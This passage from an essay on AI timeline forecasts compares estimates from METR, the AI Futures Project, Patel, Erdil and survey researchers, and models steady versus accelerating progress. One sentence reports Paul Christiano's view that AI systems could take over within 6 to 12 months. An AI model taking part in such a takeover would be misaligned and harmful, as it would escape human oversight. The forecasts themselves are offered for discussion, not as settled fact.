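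The last method also treats METR's very uncertain estimate as correct, because it keeps only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave that less than a 4% chance. If METR's evidence is five times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, a 4% chance would rise to about 17%. The factor of five is invented, and a group whose model has just failed may reasonably trust the measurement more. The staff estimates and automation levels also point to 2027 or 2028 without using the old model.

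The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect faster AI progress mostly because of what models achieved in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes his reasons on the blog Noahpinion. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both, people can check the answers, give models thousands of rounds of practice, and make progress by persistently combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

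Patel also estimates that an automated researcher working day and night, at ten times human speed, would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Progress would increase less than 50-fold if its experiments had to wait for chips. The comparison with mathematics is only partly right, because a researcher can check whether a training method raised a score, but it is much harder to check whether it was the best method to try. In Epoch AI's trials, models were weak at open-ended work of that kind.

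Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with Christiano's earlier prediction of a gradual sequence, since its last stages could still come soon.

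### Later dates and longer transitions

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has argued that better algorithms achieve little without more computing power, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Comparing medians of 2027 and 2040 makes Erdil and the AI Futures Project seem further apart than they are. Even the forecast with the 2040 median includes a 20% chance of such an event within about two years, which is very high. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2028 would do much the same at 20% as at 50%. The difference matters more for decisions that go badly if the change is late, such as whether to give up training for a profession.

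Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts a series of transformative changes between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than a single turning point. This prediction leaves the speed of the transition open, since the changes could take four years or forty.

In late 2023, before the first reasoning models, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, they could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those asked chose "about even chance" or higher.

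The same survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines that could do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later than the first. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Writing about earlier surveys of this kind, Fisher and Severini warn that people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer.

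### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

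The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. Over roughly the same period, AI improved faster than most experts expected but more slowly than in the best-known intelligence-explosion scenario.

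The group has also changed its dates considerably. At the end of 2025 it put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their evidence. They had relied on time horizons, although nobody knew how long a horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers. They now preferred to extrapolate the measured speed-up in coding, and also tried using revenue.

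These milestones differ, so the dates do not form a single series. Still, in less than a year the group went from expecting superintelligence in 2034 to thinking that AI might do all white-collar work before 2028. Forecasters should respond to evidence, and Zvi points out that a small change in acceleration can move the predicted date by years. The next few measurements could therefore easily move the dates again, in either direction.

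Good forecasts of AI's abilities are also little help in predicting its effects on society. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded.

### The evidence behind each date

| Forecaster | Main evidence | Expectation |
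|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The slow spread of electricity and other technologies | Transformative effects over decades |
| Lifland and colleagues | Research speed at Anthropic | Fully automated AI research in 2027 |
| Patel | AI's progress in mathematics | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | The need for computing power as well as better algorithms | 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, full automation by about 2040 |
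| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Their own judgement | Machines better at every task by 2047, or at every occupation by 2116 |

None of these forecasters gets a date by counting the intervals between breakthroughs. Even Kurzweil's 2045 depends on estimates of the brain's computing power. The nearest modern equivalent is the claim that doubling times are shrinking, which the AI Futures Project allows for in its models, but those doubling times are measured, not taken from a list of breakthroughs. Patel's two milestones, four-digit addition and then a Millennium Prize problem, illustrate how fast AI has improved, but Patel's forecast relies on the comparison between mathematics and AI research.

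### What new data could settle

Fisher and Severini divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about how to interpret the history of technology, and less about AI itself. In their account, the dispute rests on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. They hold that science can't prove an answer to any of these.

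They are probably right about machine intelligence, but forecasts hardly depend on whether they are. A program that designs a better chip has the same effect on the chip industry whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent.

Data can partly settle how far ahead people can predict. Todd's scores and the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario test forecasts over a year or two. Researchers could repeat these tests for forecasts over five and ten years, but not for a forecast about 2125 or a claim about the whole course of history.

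Fisher and Severini's third question can be tested if someone narrows it. They describe three possible worlds: stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, a singularity if innovations grow faster, and steady growth if the two keep pace. They cite estimates that research productivity across many fields halves about every 13 years, which favours the skeptics. For AI research alone, measuring how quickly AI's abilities double as machines take over the work would give an answer within a few years. But we would learn little from it about medicine or house-building, where trials and construction take time however clever the researchers are.

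The events of November 2026 count against the thesis in its general form. Lifland and Patel changed their forecasts by years because of new results, without needing a new theory of history. Narayanan and Kapoor fit the thesis much better. They chose to compare AI to electricity, and no measurement of Anthropic's research speed could prove that choice wrong.

Even the history of electricity can be read in more than one way. Smith cites a 2024 study by Fiszbein and colleagues, which found that once electricity was worth adopting in a particular place, productivity there rose quickly and the gains were soon complete. This is compatible with a 40-year delay. If each factory doubles its output in the year it converts, and one factory in forty converts each year, total output rises gradually for forty years, whereas it doubles in a single year if they all convert in that year. Records of how firms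 use AI, and for how much of their work, should show within a few years whether they are adopting it at about the same time.

Some disagreements are only about words, and more data won't resolve them until people define their terms. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived. Marcus replied that none of the executives making such claims had defined the term.

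### Telling an explosion from steady progress

Smith doubts that the difference between steady progress and an explosion matters as much as the debate suggests. In about three years, AI went from adding unreliably to solving problems beyond any human mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. At the present rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years, so the result may look godlike either way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, makes a related comparison with falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same to the person crossing the point of no return.

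Simple arithmetic supports Smith's view of the early stages. Suppose time horizons first double in 3.6 months. In one case every later doubling also takes 3.6 months, and in the other each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Months from now | Growth at a steady pace | Growth with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 9 | 5.7-fold | 8.6-fold |
| 12 | 10-fold | 30-fold |
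| 15 | 18-fold | 260-fold |

The second formula becomes infinite in month 18. With measurements as uncertain as METR's, nobody could tell the two formulas apart after six months, and it would still be difficult after nine. The difference would be obvious by month 15, but there would be little time left to respond.

Steady trends can also cause abrupt change without any feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast. If people supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies 0.1 units, growing 25-fold a year, the total rises from 100 to about 107 after one year, 171 after two and 1,675 after three. AI's contribution grows at the same rate throughout, but it is too small to notice until it rivals the human one.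 The calculation treats AI's work as interchangeable with people's, and to the extent that it isn't, the jump would come later or be smaller.

Some differences would remain for people who have to prepare, including how much the public knows about the most capable models. If a company keeps its best model private for three months while progress is steady, that model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of the best public model. Between months 12 and 15 of the accelerating case, it would be almost nine times as long, so tests on public models would be a poor guide to what the company had.

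Another difference is whether safety research can keep up. Smith thinks that slowing AI down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but that an explosion would leave it behind immediately. Halving the pace would delay an explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, which Smith considers a small delay. But it would be valuable to anyone who needs those years to design tests, pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

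Institutions, too, can only act so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, partly, it seems, because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A month's delay is tolerable when AI's abilities double every three or four months, but it would be much more dangerous if they doubled every two weeks. Officials would then need to have agreed on a faster procedure beforehand. Zvi adds that a plan should have a fallback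 in case nothing dramatic happens in 2027.
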